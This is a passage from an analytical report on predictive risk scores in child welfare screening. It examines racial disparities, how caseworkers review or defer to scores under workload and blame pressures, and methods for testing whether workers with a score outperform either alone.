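| --- | --- | --- |
| Screened in, raw gap | 10.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Screened in, same score and similar referral | 6.4 points | −3.1 points |
| Screened in, scores of 18 to 20 only | 9.2 points | −6.0 points |
| Child removed within three months | 3.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Child removed within three months, compared with compulsory investigations | 3.5 points | −1.7 points |

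In the simplest version of the analysis, the screen-in rate fell by about 4 percentage points for Black referrals and by less than 1 point for white ones. The overall gap narrowed sharply in the launch year and then partly widened again, but the improvement lasted among high-scoring referrals.

The researchers also estimated the gap among children with the same "potential for future maltreatment", defined as entering foster care within six months if left at home. They could observe this only for children whom staff had screened out, so they calculated a range. The gap was 8.8 to 10.4 points before the launch and 6.2 to 7.2 afterwards. Unequal reporting still affects this measure, because a screened-out child will usually enter foster care only if somebody calls again, but the fall is harder to dismiss than a fall in the raw gap alone.

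Fogliato and colleagues found no significant change in the gap, and in Cheng and colleagues' rerun the raw gap fell by less than a point. These results contradict Rittenhouse and colleagues less than they seem to. Both earlier studies used only about a year and a half of decisions before the launch, and the gap just before the launch was unusually small. The margin of error in Fogliato and colleagues' regression was also wide enough to include a fall of 3 points or a similar increase.

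The larger doubt is whether the score caused the change. Around the time of the launch, the county also gave screeners new duties and relaxed its rules on field visits. Either change could have affected Black and white families differently, although Rittenhouse and colleagues say they know of no other changes in screening that coincided with the launch.

The researchers credit much of the improvement to the high-risk default, but this is also hard to reconcile with the software fault. They describe the fault as affecting only a small fraction of referrals, whereas Fogliato and colleagues found that only 22 percent of the displayed scores were exactly right and that the flag was missing from more than two thirds of the referrals that should have had it. For most of the period after launch, staff handling a high-risk referral usually saw no default. The displayed scores may have helped, since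 most were wrong by only a few points, but the default probably did less than the researchers suggest.

The fall in the removal gap looks too large for screening alone to explain. Investigators do not see the score, so it could affect removals only by changing which families they visited. Only 9.2 percent of screened-in discretionary referrals led to a removal within three months. For a 3.3-point change in the screening gap to cause a 1.9-point change in the removal gap, more than half of the affected families would have had to lose a child. This is only a rough check, because staff also screened in high-risk families in place of low-risk ones within each racial group, which the change in the screening gap does not show. But in Michigan, Jason Baron and other economists attributed at most 19 percent of the unjustified racial gap in foster care to call screeners, and most of the rest to investigators.

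The opioid crisis, which mainly affected white communities, could explain some of the change by increasing removals of white children. The comparison with compulsory investigations would not fully correct for this, since a caregiver's substance abuse appears in 21.5 percent of discretionary referrals but 3.5 percent of compulsory ones. The researchers adjust for whether a referral mentions drugs, but not for drug cases becoming more serious. The comparison with compulsory investigations is also less precise, and its 95 percent confidence interval would just include no effect.

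### Fewer errors for both groups

A gap can narrow because staff miss more children in danger, so Rittenhouse and colleagues also looked at missed children and needless investigations. They count a child as missed if staff screened out the referral and the child entered foster care within six months. They measure needless investigations in two ways. The table gives each error as a percentage of all the group's discretionary referrals.

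| Error | White referrals, before → after | Black referrals, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screened out, then a child removed within six months | 1.5 → 1.2 | 3.0 → 2.7 |
| Screened in, but no removal within six months | 37.0 → 35.6 | 42.8 → 41.2 |
| Screened in, but no allegation substantiated | 21.7 → 17.8 | 24.8 → 20.2 |

All the errors became less common for both Black and white referrals. Missed children became 22 percent less common among white referrals and 11 percent less common among Black ones, which suggests that staff began investigating high-risk white families they had previously overlooked. The decrease for Black referrals is only just statistically significant on a one-sided test. Needless investigations rose among compulsory referrals over the same period, so their fall among discretionary ones was not part of a county-wide trend. The same check is not possible for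 missed children, because staff never screen out compulsory referrals.

The improvement varied by score. Among referrals with the highest scores, staff missed fewer children but carried out more investigations that did not lead to a removal. Those investigations may still have helped, since a family can receive services without losing a child. This measure would count an investigation as an error even if it made a removal unnecessary.

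These results are encouraging, but two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, disclose that they built the tool under contract, still work with the county and have interests in a data consulting company. In an earlier evaluation, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, who did not build the tool, also found a smaller racial gap in screening. But they found that the gap in accuracy may have widened, because decisions about white children improved more.

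### Colorado, where the score and the workers erred differently

In the trial by Grimon and Mills, software randomly assigned access to the score, so the trial can separate the score's effect from other changes. Teams without the score were about 20 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. Among children with below-median scores, the gap was about 60 points. When teams could see the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children.

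A 60-point gap is suspiciously large, and this one is based on few children. The trial included 170 Black children, just under 4 percent of the sample. Grimon and Mills divided them by score and by access, which left only 23 children in the smallest group. Siblings share a screening decision, so that group contains even fewer independent decisions. Across all the Black children, access lowered the screen-in rate by 13 points, but that estimate is imprecise. The size of the effect also depends on how the researchers define race. They detected no increase in harm among the low-scoring Black children, but the group was so small that they could have missed a serious one. The result is promising but needs to be tested in a larger trial.

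The findings on ethnicity and income are based on more children. Teams without the score investigated Hispanic children about as often as other children, and low-income children (those whose families received food stamps) about as often as those from better-off families. Grimon and Mills calculated that if the agency had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores, it would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did. The workers' judgment prevented a gap that the score alone would have created, much as staff did in New Zealand, where the model alone would have screened in more Māori children.

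But a gap of zero may not be the right target. Hispanic and low-income children in the control group had significantly more harm in the hospital data than other children. If they were in more danger, equal investigation rates may mean that the teams were missing some of them. Grimon and Mills reply that the additional investigations under the score-alone rule would not have reduced harm in these groups more than the teams with the score did. This is plausible, but it depends on their assumptions about what an investigation achieves, because no family in the trial was subject to the rule.

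Children's outcomes are more useful here than investigation rates. Access to the score appears to have cut the gaps in hospital-recorded harm by 50 to 80 percent for Black children, Hispanic children, girls and low-income children, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. An earlier draft reported a highly significant joint result, but Grimon and Mills later found that a statistical command had handled their data incorrectly. They think the data still make it unlikely that access widened the gaps by ethnicity, gender or income, though they are more cautious about race.

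In Northampton County, Baron and colleagues found no evidence that showing supervisors the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes. This matters because supervisors there responded strongly to high scores, and a biased score would probably do the most harm when supervisors act on it. The trial could still have missed a modest change in the disparities.

### Tools that investigators see

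The evidence on income is less reassuring for tools used during investigations than for those used at the hotline. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) compared about a million investigations from before and after 121 counties in eight states adopted such tools. Most of these counties used Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, which flags children whose predicted chance of another confirmed case of maltreatment within a year is above 50 percent. A supervisor then reviews the file.

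After the algorithmic tools were adopted, the share of investigations that confirmed maltreatment fell by 0.8 percentage points for Black children, 1.2 for Hispanic children, and 0.5 for white children. The decline for white children was not statistically significant. Eiermann concludes that the tools reduced confirmations among minorities in particular. But the differences between these declines are small enough to be due to chance, so they are weak evidence that any racial gap narrowed.

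Among the tenth of children at highest risk, confirmations rose by 2.1 points. These children were 1.4 times as likely as the average investigated child to come from a family on public assistance. Eiermann infers from this that the tools increased intervention among poor families, but he did not estimate that effect directly. He also built his own risk scores, because the companies' scores were not available.

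The estimates are also somewhat inconsistent. Confirmations fell by 0.8 points overall, but the results for the ten risk groups average to a small rise. Eiermann matched the children in each group separately, so the figures need not agree exactly, but a difference in direction suggests that the results depend on the matching. It is reasonable to expect a tool that increases attention to high-risk families to increase attention to poor ones, but how much it does so, and whether the children benefit, is uncertain.

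### How both claims can be true

The claim that workers correct the score is compatible with the claim that the score corrects workers, because workers with a score can have a smaller racial gap than either the score alone or workers without one. In Allegheny, the gap was about 7 points for workers with the score and about 18 points for the score alone. The raw gap was also about 3 points smaller for workers with the score than for workers without it.

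The two claims also tend to concern different sources of the gap. A score applies the same weights to every family, so it can't treat two families with identical records differently because of a screener's impression of a Black parent. But it doesn't correct for any unfairness in those records. Workers can disregard an old conviction or repeated calls from a hostile neighbour, but they may judge similar families differently by race. Colorado seems to show both effects. The score was associated with fewer investigations of low-scoring Black children, while workers avoided the extra investigations of Hispanic and low-income children that would have resulted from following the score alone.

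Combining scores with workers' discretion does not always narrow the racial gap. Workers could override low scores more often for Black families than for white ones, which would undo the benefit of a common score. Cheng and colleagues cite research on bail in which judges did something similar, and their decisions became more racially unequal than either the algorithm's recommendations or judges' earlier decisions. Fogliato and colleagues found no such pattern in Allegheny, but other counties cannot assume the same of their staff.

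### The critics' reply

Some critics think the size of the gap is the wrong thing to argue about. A county can close the gap by investigating more white families who did not need a visit, without investigating fewer Black families. Two groups can also have equal rates because the agency investigates both too often. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that debates over an algorithm's fairness do not address "the core structural issues at work", and accept that their own study leaves out the wider social and economic setting.

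Racial disparities begin before anyone sees a risk score. About 13.5 percent of Allegheny County's population is Black, but more than half of its referrals involve a Black child. Even if screeners treated every referral fairly, Black families would still be investigated at a much higher rate. Rittenhouse and colleagues say that a screening tool cannot change who gets reported, and that unjustified gaps in screening remained after Allegheny launched its tool.

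*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) adds that the Allegheny tool has made decisions more complex, and calls it ironic that call screeners now have to mitigate its biases. It also warns that scoring families draws attention away from the social conditions that bring poor families to an agency's notice. On this view, the disparity is smaller in workers' decisions partly because they are correcting a problem that the county created by introducing the tool.

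The criticism is strongest against the claim that a score makes screening just. It is weaker as an argument for returning to workers' judgment alone, because Allegheny workers' decisions already showed a gap of nearly 11 points before the tool existed, and 6 points of it remained between similar referrals with the same score. A county that drops its score still receives the same unequal flow of calls and has to decide which families to visit. To judge whether either group is better off, it would need to know how much investigations help and harm Black and white families, which Rittenhouse and colleagues say nobody knows yet.

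## How review breaks down in daily work

Workers can correct a score, or narrow a racial gap that it would create, only if they judge the referral themselves. A county can require a person to make every decision and still get very little judgment. The most detailed study of how this happens is *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022). The researchers spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County, which had used its tool for about five years. The sample is small, and people don't always describe their own use of a score accurately. One screener said the score had never changed a recommendation, but the researchers watched the same person switch from screening out to screening in because the score was high.

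### Guessing what the score contains

Most of these workers knew little about how the tool worked or what data it used. They had learned to run it years earlier, but few could recall anyone telling them what went into it, and one screener asked the interviewer to explain what did. The county publishes long technical reports on the model but tells its screeners little about it, because it worries that they would alter the data to get the score they wanted.

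The workers came up with theories instead. They bet on what a score would be, talked over surprising ones with colleagues, and ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. Kawakami and colleagues compared some of their beliefs with the developers' published account of the model:

| What many or some workers believed | What the published model did |
| --- | --- |
| More past referrals raise the score | Correct |
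| Younger alleged victims raise the score | Largely correct |
| More people on the referral raise the score | True of parents, alleged victims and alleged perpetrators, but a larger number of children lowered it |
| Any contact with public services raises the score | Partly true, but one group of mental health diagnoses slightly lowered it, and benefits records no longer counted |
| The type of allegation makes little or no difference | The model had included it since 2018 |

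The published account describes the model introduced in late 2018, which the county has since revised, so some of these beliefs may have been more accurate than they look.

Mistakes like these matter because workers adjust for what they think the score contains. A supervisor who believes the score leaves out the allegation will count it again, though the score already partly reflects it. A screener who thinks benefits records push scores up may dismiss a poor family's high score when something else caused it. In Douglas County, some caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the model did not use criminal records. Eiermann and colleagues also never saw a team question a score that matched its own view, so a wrong score that did so would have gone unexamined.

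An agency could look for this problem by comparing the written reasons for overrides with the model's inputs. A reason such as "High because of public assistance" is a warning sign if the model has no benefits data. Another is a referral that someone scored several times with different people listed, although some reruns are honest corrections.

Training, the obvious remedy, had discouraging results in Douglas County. After three hours of it, some caseworkers still did not know which records the model used or what the score meant, and some admitted that they had not read the materials.

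Several Allegheny workers wanted an explanation with each score, such as the three factors that had influenced it most. The county's worry about gaming is reasonable where workers supply the inputs, as they do for a Wisconsin tool described below. But Allegheny's tool takes most of its inputs from county databases, so screeners can alter fewer of them, and withholding explanations did not stop screeners from experimenting. An agency can at least tell workers what the score leaves out, as the county in Grimon and Mills's trial did. The trial could not show whether this helped, but telling workers takes very little effort and gives them nothing to manipulate.

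### Busy days

Kawakami and colleagues watched two supervisors make 14 decisions with the tool in an hour and a half. That is about six and a half minutes per decision, including the time supervisors spent explaining their thinking to the researchers. This may be enough time for many referrals, since a screener has already researched the family and recommended a decision. But one screener said they relied on the score more when they were in a hurry.

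The trials of risk scores did not establish whether a shortage of investigators changes how staff respond to the scores. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System Load on Child Welfare Screening*, a study still in progress at the time. Two of the researchers worked for Allegheny County's Department of Human Services. They tested whether decisions on 64,870 discretionary referrals varied with the number of active cases in the system and the number of referrals per screener that day, adjusting for the score, the screener and other details.

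Staff screened in fewer families when they were busier. By the study's estimates, 100 more active cases would lower the chance of screening in a typical referral from about 48 percent to about 44 percent, and one more referral per screener that day would lower it by about one percentage point. Staff departed from the score most often when the workload was high or low. They investigated more of the low-scoring families on quiet days and closed more of the high-scoring ones on busy days.

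Tang and colleagues see this as a useful human contribution, because the score doesn't include workload. They found that when the number of open investigations rose by 1 percent, investigations took about 1.6 percent longer. An agency that never adjusted for workload could build up so many open investigations that children in danger would wait longer for help. But a family can get a different answer to the same allegation on a different day, and the study doesn't show that the high-scoring children whom staff turned away on busy days were safe.

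Busy days may also bring different kinds of calls, so the researchers used the number of screeners on the rota to isolate the effect of the daily call load. The main results held up, and the interviews also support them. One supervisor closed a referral with a score of 13 partly to spare the caseworkers. That may have been a sensible use of scarce staff, but a record that shows only "screened out" makes the decision look like a conclusion about the child.

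Time pressure and inexperience can also go together. AiCAN's national survey, *児童虐待対応における AI 利用に関する調査研究事業報告書*, found that about half the staff of Japan's child guidance centres had less than three years' experience, and that busier centres tended to have a larger share of inexperienced staff. The busiest centres may therefore have both the least time and the least experience for questioning a score.

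An agency can check for hurried review by measuring the time between opening the score and recording the decision. Quick decisions are not always careless. The quickest ones in Douglas County concerned families with no history, and the allegations were plainly too minor or too old to act on. Decisions made in seconds on referrals with long histories are more worrying, as is a sharp fall in the time per referral on busy days.

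Override rates also need careful interpretation. In Allegheny, the odds that staff would depart from the score were more than twice as high if the family already had an open investigation or was receiving services. Staff probably made many of these overrides only because someone was already visiting the family, so agencies should count overrides for such families separately.

The researchers propose building workload into the tools. A simpler option is for managers to announce a higher threshold for busy periods and record when it applies. Each supervisor would then not have to guess how much caseworkers can handle, and the agency could later check what happened to the families it turned away.

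### Who answers for an override

Allegheny's analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the high-risk default. Nobody had told the workers what rate was too high, but several believed they had exceeded an unstated limit in some months. Some screeners and supervisors said they sometimes followed the score against their own judgment. One participant described helping screeners work out whether they had to assign a family with a high score but no current safety concern, because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

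Supervisors also faced pressure from caseworkers, who complained when they were sent to a family for no apparent reason. Supervisors could not easily justify these visits because caseworkers do not see the score.

The slight automation bias that earlier research found in Allegheny could therefore be partly obedience. A screener may follow a flag they think is wrong. Teaching that screener about the limits of algorithms would not help, because they already doubt the flag.

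Fear of blame after a tragedy would also discourage supervisors from overriding high scores. Suppose a supervisor overrides a score of 19 and the child is later badly hurt. The file will show the warning, who dismissed it and when. If the supervisor instead follows the score and the visit turns out to be needless, they can point to the protocol, and the case will probably never reach the news.

Following a low score gives staff less protection from blame. The Japan Times (2023) reported that a four-year-old girl in Mie Prefecture had died after officials decided, based on an AI assessment, not to take her into temporary custody. The system showed the proportion of past cases in which staff had taken the child into custody. But *児童虐待評価AIをめぐる報道を振り返っておく* (岸本 and 工藤, 2025), a University of Osaka review of the press coverage, states that staff had decided before they ran the AI. People can evidently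 blame a score for a decision it did not influence. Any agency could check whether its staff opened the score before or after they decided.

It is hard to say how much fear of blame changes decisions overall, because the evidence is mostly what workers told interviewers. There is also one recorded discussion in Douglas County, in which a team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision to close a referral "because of the score". Such a worry could affect decisions even if it was mistaken. In Allegheny, supervisors overrode many high-risk defaults in the tool's early years, but the workers Kawakami and colleagues interviewed later thought they had come to disagree with the score less often. In the western county, by contrast, the score's effects faded.

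If staff are afraid to disagree, an agency might find in its records that they often override low scores but almost never high ones, or that overrides drop after each meeting about override rates. A very low override rate could also mean that the score is good, or that the threshold is so high that few people would dispute a flag.

More seriously, an override log misses workers who change their minds before recording anything. The screener who switched to screening in while the researchers watched would appear in the log as having agreed with the score. To find such cases, an agency has to record the worker's first judgment before showing the score, as the New Zealand trial did. The monthly meeting could then discuss why workers changed their decisions and what happened to the families, instead of how often workers disagreed with the score.

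### Paperwork in place of judgment

Staff have to write down their reasons when they override Allegheny's high-risk default. The designers wanted this step to make people pause and reflect. Workers mostly found it tedious, and Kawakami and colleagues think workers may sometimes have accepted a high score to avoid the extra work.

The form also allowed workers to report scores that looked wrong, but many comments got no reply. Some workers felt that the replies they did get only explained why the score was right, and a few stopped commenting. The form seems to have failed at both of its purposes, although the evidence is again from interviews, and nobody compared decisions made with and without the form.

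Written reasons for overriding the score can become a formality, partly because only staff who disagree with it have to give them. Haim and Vaithianathan's suggestion of letting staff reject a default by writing down a reason would have the same weakness. An agency could instead ask staff for a one-sentence explanation of a random sample of decisions, including those that follow the score. Signs that the writing has become a formality include identical reasons for different families, reasons that mention nothing from the current call, and a steady fall in the number of comments about the tool.

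Paperwork can also distort the information that goes into a tool. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* describes two years of fieldwork at a Wisconsin agency that serves families after the state has confirmed maltreatment. A researcher sat in on 80 meetings and interviewed 20 staff. The agency's tools show what can happen when a required form has automatic consequences, although they play no part in screening.

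The agency had to use Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS), a 104-item assessment designed as a structured way to share information about a child. The state now also uses it to decide which mental health services a foster child gets, what level of foster home the child needs and how much the foster parents are paid. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* reports that caseworkers exaggerated children's needs to get the payment that would keep a placement going, and that new staff learned from experienced colleagues how to do this without raising suspicion.

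Some staff had good reasons for altering scores. Good foster homes were scarce, and the formula penalised foster parents who did well by reducing their payment as the child improved. One consultant described a child who became seriously ill every holiday season, so that a foster parent had to leave work. The form covered only the previous 30 days and would have missed the coming illness, so staff edited the scores in advance. A programme director did not regard any of this as gaming, and said staff adapted the tool "to make it work for the people". But the agency also sent children to therapy they did not need, and its data no longer showed reliably how the children were doing.

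These caseworkers still exercised judgment, but they did so by changing the inputs, which a log of overrides would not record. Something similar may happen on a small scale in Allegheny, where one worker avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when entering the allegation type, for fear of raising the score unfairly. An agency might detect this by looking for an unusual number of scores just on the convenient side of a cut-off, or for inputs that staff edited shortly before the final decision.

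The same Wisconsin agency had more success with a tool it designed itself. In regular meetings, a team scores each case in seven areas, including the child's relationships and the support available to the caregivers. Supervisors track the scores, and a decline in some areas leads to a consultation with a specialist. The tool does not predict anything. The agency trained all its staff in the underlying approach and set aside meeting time. It taught only one member of each team the scoring rules, so the others could concentrate on the discussion.

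Staff said that the meetings supported new caseworkers and kept discussions focused. The researchers write that the tool leads to better outcomes for families, but they base this on observation and interviews, mostly with experienced staff, rather than on measured outcomes. Many agencies buy a risk score to save time, but this example shows how much training and meeting time an agency may need before a form helps people think.

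### Too many flags, or flags too poor to use

A flag that is usually wrong is of little use even to a worker with time, training and nothing to fear. Illinois had this problem with Rapid Safety Feedback, a tool from the nonprofit Eckerd Connects and the company Mindshare Technology. It gave children reported to the state hotline a score from 1 to 100 for their risk of death or severe injury within two years. Miller (2017), in *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program*, quotes the Chicago Tribune's findings from internal state data that more than 4,100 children had a score of 90 percent or higher and 369 children under nine had a score of 100 percent. A 17-month-old who died after at least ten investigations had not received a high-risk score.

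If the scores had been accurate probabilities, about 3,700 or more of those children would have been killed or severely injured within two years in Illinois alone. In the whole country, about 2,000 children a year die from abuse and neglect. Severe injuries are more common than deaths, but it's still very hard to believe that the scores were accurate probabilities.

The state ended the programme in December 2017, when its child welfare director said it "didn't seem to be predicting much". This judgement was not a formal evaluation, and a few missed deaths cannot show that a tool is useless, because deaths are rare and hard to predict. Eckerd Connects stood by its model and blamed errors in the state's data. The data did have errors and gaps, and the state also had to erase allegations that investigators had not confirmed (Route Fifty, *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children*,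 2017). That may be why a child with so many investigations did not score highly. The state considered seeking a change in the law so it could keep those records (Associated Press, 2017).

The number of flags was probably only part of the problem. Reviewing all 4,100 files at an hour each would take two people about a year, which a state agency could afford. But Illinois sent the alerts to front-line caseworkers, who had no training in the system, instead of to supervisors. A caseworker who reads that a child has a 100 percent chance of death or serious injury can hardly treat it as one piece of information among many. The developer said it would reword the alerts to describe how a child's case compared with past ones.

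The tool was supposed to come with more support than this. *Examining the effects of the Eckerd rapid safety feedback process* (Parker, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes a full process in which quality reviewers check the work on a case while the investigation is still open, and coach staff where needed. This seems better than an alert alone, because a second person checks the investigator's work as well as the score. Eiermann's study of counties that mostly used this tool could not separate the effects of the coaching and the score.

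Wisconsin had a smaller version of the same problem. An algorithm there refers foster children who may be at risk of sex trafficking to a specialist team. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* reports that the team received many more cases but no more staff, and that the children who most needed its expertise got too little attention. An agency's records would show this failure as a growing queue of unreviewed flags, or as flags that staff close without a note or any other action. If the problem is instead that the flags are inaccurate, reviewers will reject most of them, and flagged children will turn out to have been harmed little more often than unflagged children.

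Japan's Children and Families Agency postponed the introduction of a national AI tool after it was wrong in about 60 percent of test cases. *Japan postpones deploying AI tool to detect child abuse* (Sakamaki, 2025) reported the decision in March 2025. The tool was meant to judge the urgency of cases at child guidance centres and help staff decide whether to remove a child from an abusive home. The government had invited bids to develop and test it in January 2024, according to the agency's *Development of algorithm and test of construct of the national determination tool* (2024).

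Tossing a coin would get a yes-or-no question wrong only half the time. Requiring staff to review the tool's answers would not have solved this, because they would have had to assess each case themselves to know which answers to reject. Inexperienced staff, who make up much of the workforce in the busiest centres, would probably have found that hardest. An agency can test any new tool in the same way by scoring past cases, asking experienced staff to read a sample of the flagged files, and counting how many flags they would have acted on.

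## How to test whether worker and score together beat either alone

To test for complementarity, an agency has to compare how children fare under three arrangements: workers deciding without a score, workers deciding with one, and the score deciding alone. Worker and score are complementary if children fare better under the second than under either of the others. Asking experienced staff whether they agree with a tool's flags can't replace this comparison, because their answers don't show which judgments about the children are right. The randomised trial in Colorado compared workers with and without a score, but state law ruled out letting the score decide alone, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate how that would turn out.

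### Why old records can't fill the gap

A score deciding alone would pick different families from the ones workers picked, and the records contain little information about those families. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) analyzed 83,311 Allegheny referrals from 2010 to 2014 but had data on later foster care placements only for children whom staff had screened in. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) found the same gap in the county's records of substantiated allegations and offers of services.

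These selective labels limit what an agency can learn from its own success rate. After Allegheny introduced its tool, the share of investigated referrals for which the county opened a case rose from 18 to 21 percent, and the share it connected to an already open case rose from 19 to 23 percent, according to the 2020 study *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Investigations seem to have become more productive, but these figures exclude families the county did not investigate.

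Some outcomes, such as a new report to the hotline, are visible for every child, but *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) and later work treat the investigation as something that can change the outcome. A screener needs to know how much danger a child faces if nobody visits, so *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) defines the target for hotline screening as the risk of a new report within six months if the agency screens the referral out. Nobody can observe that risk for a child the agency investigated. If the child comes to no harm, the visit may have protected the child or may have been unnecessary.

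Hospital records cover children whether or not an investigator came, but they miss some harm. Grimon and Mills matched children to the statewide records by name, birth date and gender, and 86 percent of the hospital visits they found were in the trial county. A child whose family had moved out of Colorado would look unharmed in these records, as would a neglected child who never needed a hospital.

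The agency's own measures can also give different results. In the trial, access to the score was associated with 12.5 percent fewer repeat reports from the police and 7.6 percent fewer from education professionals. Both changes could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20 and 0.47), but they illustrate how a count of repeat reports might depend on who makes the reports.

### What randomisation can recover

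Random assignment lets researchers compare workers with and without a score even though many outcomes are missing, as Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* Suppose a trial has 1,000 children in each group, and teams screen out 700 in each. If 60 of the children screened out without scores later come to harm, compared with 45 of those screened out with scores, the teams with scores missed 15 fewer children.

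Both groups should contain about the same number of children who would come to harm without a visit. The teams with scores must therefore have investigated 15 more of these children and, since they made the same number of visits, 15 fewer of the others. They made 30 fewer mistakes, although nobody knows how many either group made in total. The calculation assumes that the score affects children only through the screening decision, which is reasonable where investigators don't see the score.

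Ben-Michael and colleagues can give only a range for how well an algorithm would do if it decided alone. Each unseen outcome is either harm or no harm, so they work out the best and worst results the algorithm could have had. They applied the method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to require cash bail for arrested people. The judge saw a risk assessment for a random selection of them. The judge's error rate was the same with and without the assessment. The assessment alone did significantly worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime.

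So the judge and the assessment were not complementary, but replacing the judge with the assessment would also have been a mistake, partly because the assessment was stricter. It recommended cash bail in 36.5 percent of the cases that the judge decided without seeing it, while the judge required cash bail in 25.2 percent. A fairer comparison would have made both equally strict, as Grimon and Mills did in Colorado. The trial also covered only one judge.

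### A best case for the score alone

Grimon and Mills independently developed a similar method. They used the control group, where workers had decided without seeing scores, and asked what would have happened if the agency had used only the scores to decide. They ranked the children by predicted risk and assumed that the agency would investigate the top 30 percent, about the share workers had investigated. Each child then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether workers investigated and whether the child ranked in the top 30 percent.

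| | Score would screen in | Score would screen out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers screened in | Use the child's recorded harm | Use the recorded harm, and assume the child would have been no worse off without the visit |
| Workers screened out | Subtract an assumed benefit of a visit from the recorded harm | Use the child's recorded harm |

Where workers and the score agree, the hospital records show what happened. Where they disagree, the researchers chose assumptions that favour the score. Cancelling a visit that workers had made costs the child nothing, while adding a visit helps by an amount R, which the researchers varied:

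harm with an added visit = the larger of (recorded harm − R) and the lowest possible harm

Recorded harm can't fall below the index value for a child with no relevant hospital visits. This floor matters a lot because about 59 percent of control children never went to hospital during the follow-up, so an added investigation can't reduce their recorded harm. Workers in the control group investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at similar rates, so the score would have added investigations for roughly 21 percent of the children (70 percent of the top 30 percent). Without the floor, an R of a quarter of a standard deviation would lower average harm by about 0.05 standard deviations, as much as giving workers the score did.

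With the floor in place and any R below one standard deviation, children did better under workers who had the score than in this best case for the score alone. One standard deviation would be a very large benefit, since children who entered foster care differed from other children by only about half that much. For larger values of R, outcomes were about equal. The difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero at any realistic value of R.

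The best case overstates how well the score alone would do. It assumes that visits help children whom only the score would select and do nothing for those whom only workers select. These two disagreement cells are the same size, because workers and the score each select 30 percent for investigation. If visits helped equally in both cells, the gains and losses would roughly cancel, and the score alone would do about as well as workers alone. It would then do worse than workers with the score by about 0.05 standard deviations, the difference found in the trial.

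A score could do slightly better than this, though. Some visits may make things worse for a family, so cancelling them would help, and a different model might rank children better. Grimon and Mills also tested an "oracle" rule that investigates the 30 percent of children who later came to the most harm, which no real model could do because it requires perfect foresight. Again under favourable assumptions, the rule beat workers with the score if a visit was worth more than half a standard deviation, so there is room for improvement.

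This method also can't show whether workers alone do better than the score alone. Under its assumptions, disagreeing with workers can only improve the score's results, so the score was certain to do better.

### Would a compulsory threshold have helped?

No Colorado county could let the score decide everything, but a county could consider requiring staff to investigate every child above a certain score where the law permits it. Grimon and Mills tested this idea by looking at children who scored 20 but whom the teams screened out, since such a rule would apply to them first. In the trial, these children later came to far more harm than average when the team could not see the score, but only slightly more than average when it could.

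A compulsory threshold might therefore have helped a county whose teams worked without scores, but teams that could see the score left little excess harm for it to prevent. Investigators had also already visited 30 percent of the top-scoring children in the year before the referral.

The evidence is thin, however. If 5% of the children in the trial scored 20, the team screened out only about 80 children with that score in each group, so the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Average harm can also be nearly normal even when a few children are in serious danger. And the test measures how much harm the screened-out children suffered, not how much a visit would have prevented. Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey estimated the effect of visits directly in their study of Allegheny's threshold and found that visits reduced injuries. Both results can be right, because a group with nearly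 average harm may still include children whom a visit would help.

Grimon and Mills conclude that humans with algorithms "outperformed either party on its own". Their trial gives fairly good evidence that workers do better with the score than without it. Workers with the score probably also do better than the score alone, since they at least matched it under assumptions that favored the score. But that second comparison depends on the effects of visits that nobody made, and the difference could be zero, so "outperformed" is too strong.

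### Auditing overrides

An agency that has not run a trial can still examine its overrides. Suppose that over a year, workers decline to investigate 300 flagged referrals and investigate 300 unflagged ones instead, and that each referral concerns one child. Suppose also that without an investigation, 10 percent of the children in the first group and 25 percent of those in the second would come to harm.

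| | Flagged, but workers declined | Unflagged, but workers investigated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Referrals | 300 | 300 |
| Children who would come to harm without a visit | 30 (10%) | 75 (25%) |
| Harm in later records if visits prevent two fifths of it | 30 (10%) | 45 (15%) |

By overriding the flags, workers reach 75 harmed children instead of 30, a gain of 45.

The agency can observe the 10 percent approximately. Nobody visited those families, so hospital records show what happened without a visit, unless a later report led to one. The agency has to estimate the 25 percent, because it did visit those families. If visits prevent two fifths of the harm, the records will show 45 harmed children in the second group, and the workers' advantage will seem to be 15 children instead of 45. The more harm the visits prevent, the more the records will understate the workers' advantage.

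An agency could make the opposite mistake by counting whatever the investigators found. They might find an old injury in a quarter of the homes they visited, but nobody checked for one in the other 300. The audit has to use the same measure for both groups, and that measure can't require a visit.

The most reliable way to estimate the missing rate is to assign visits at random among a small set of unflagged, borderline referrals, if the agency can accept that. Another is to compare screeners who differ in how readily they investigate, provided that referrals reach them more or less by chance. When one screener decides against visiting the kind of family that a colleague would have visited, later records show what happens without a visit. Researchers have used such differences between judges to study bail. The comparison would mislead where supervisors give hard cases to senior staff, as they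 sometimes did in Allegheny.

With 300 referrals in each group, the gain of 45 children has a margin of error of about 18 either way. With 30 in each group, the expected gain would be 4.5 children with a margin of nearly 6, so a small county would need to combine several years of referrals. If visits prevent two fifths of the harm, reaching 45 more children means 18 fewer are hurt.

### Testing whether workers know something the score doesn't

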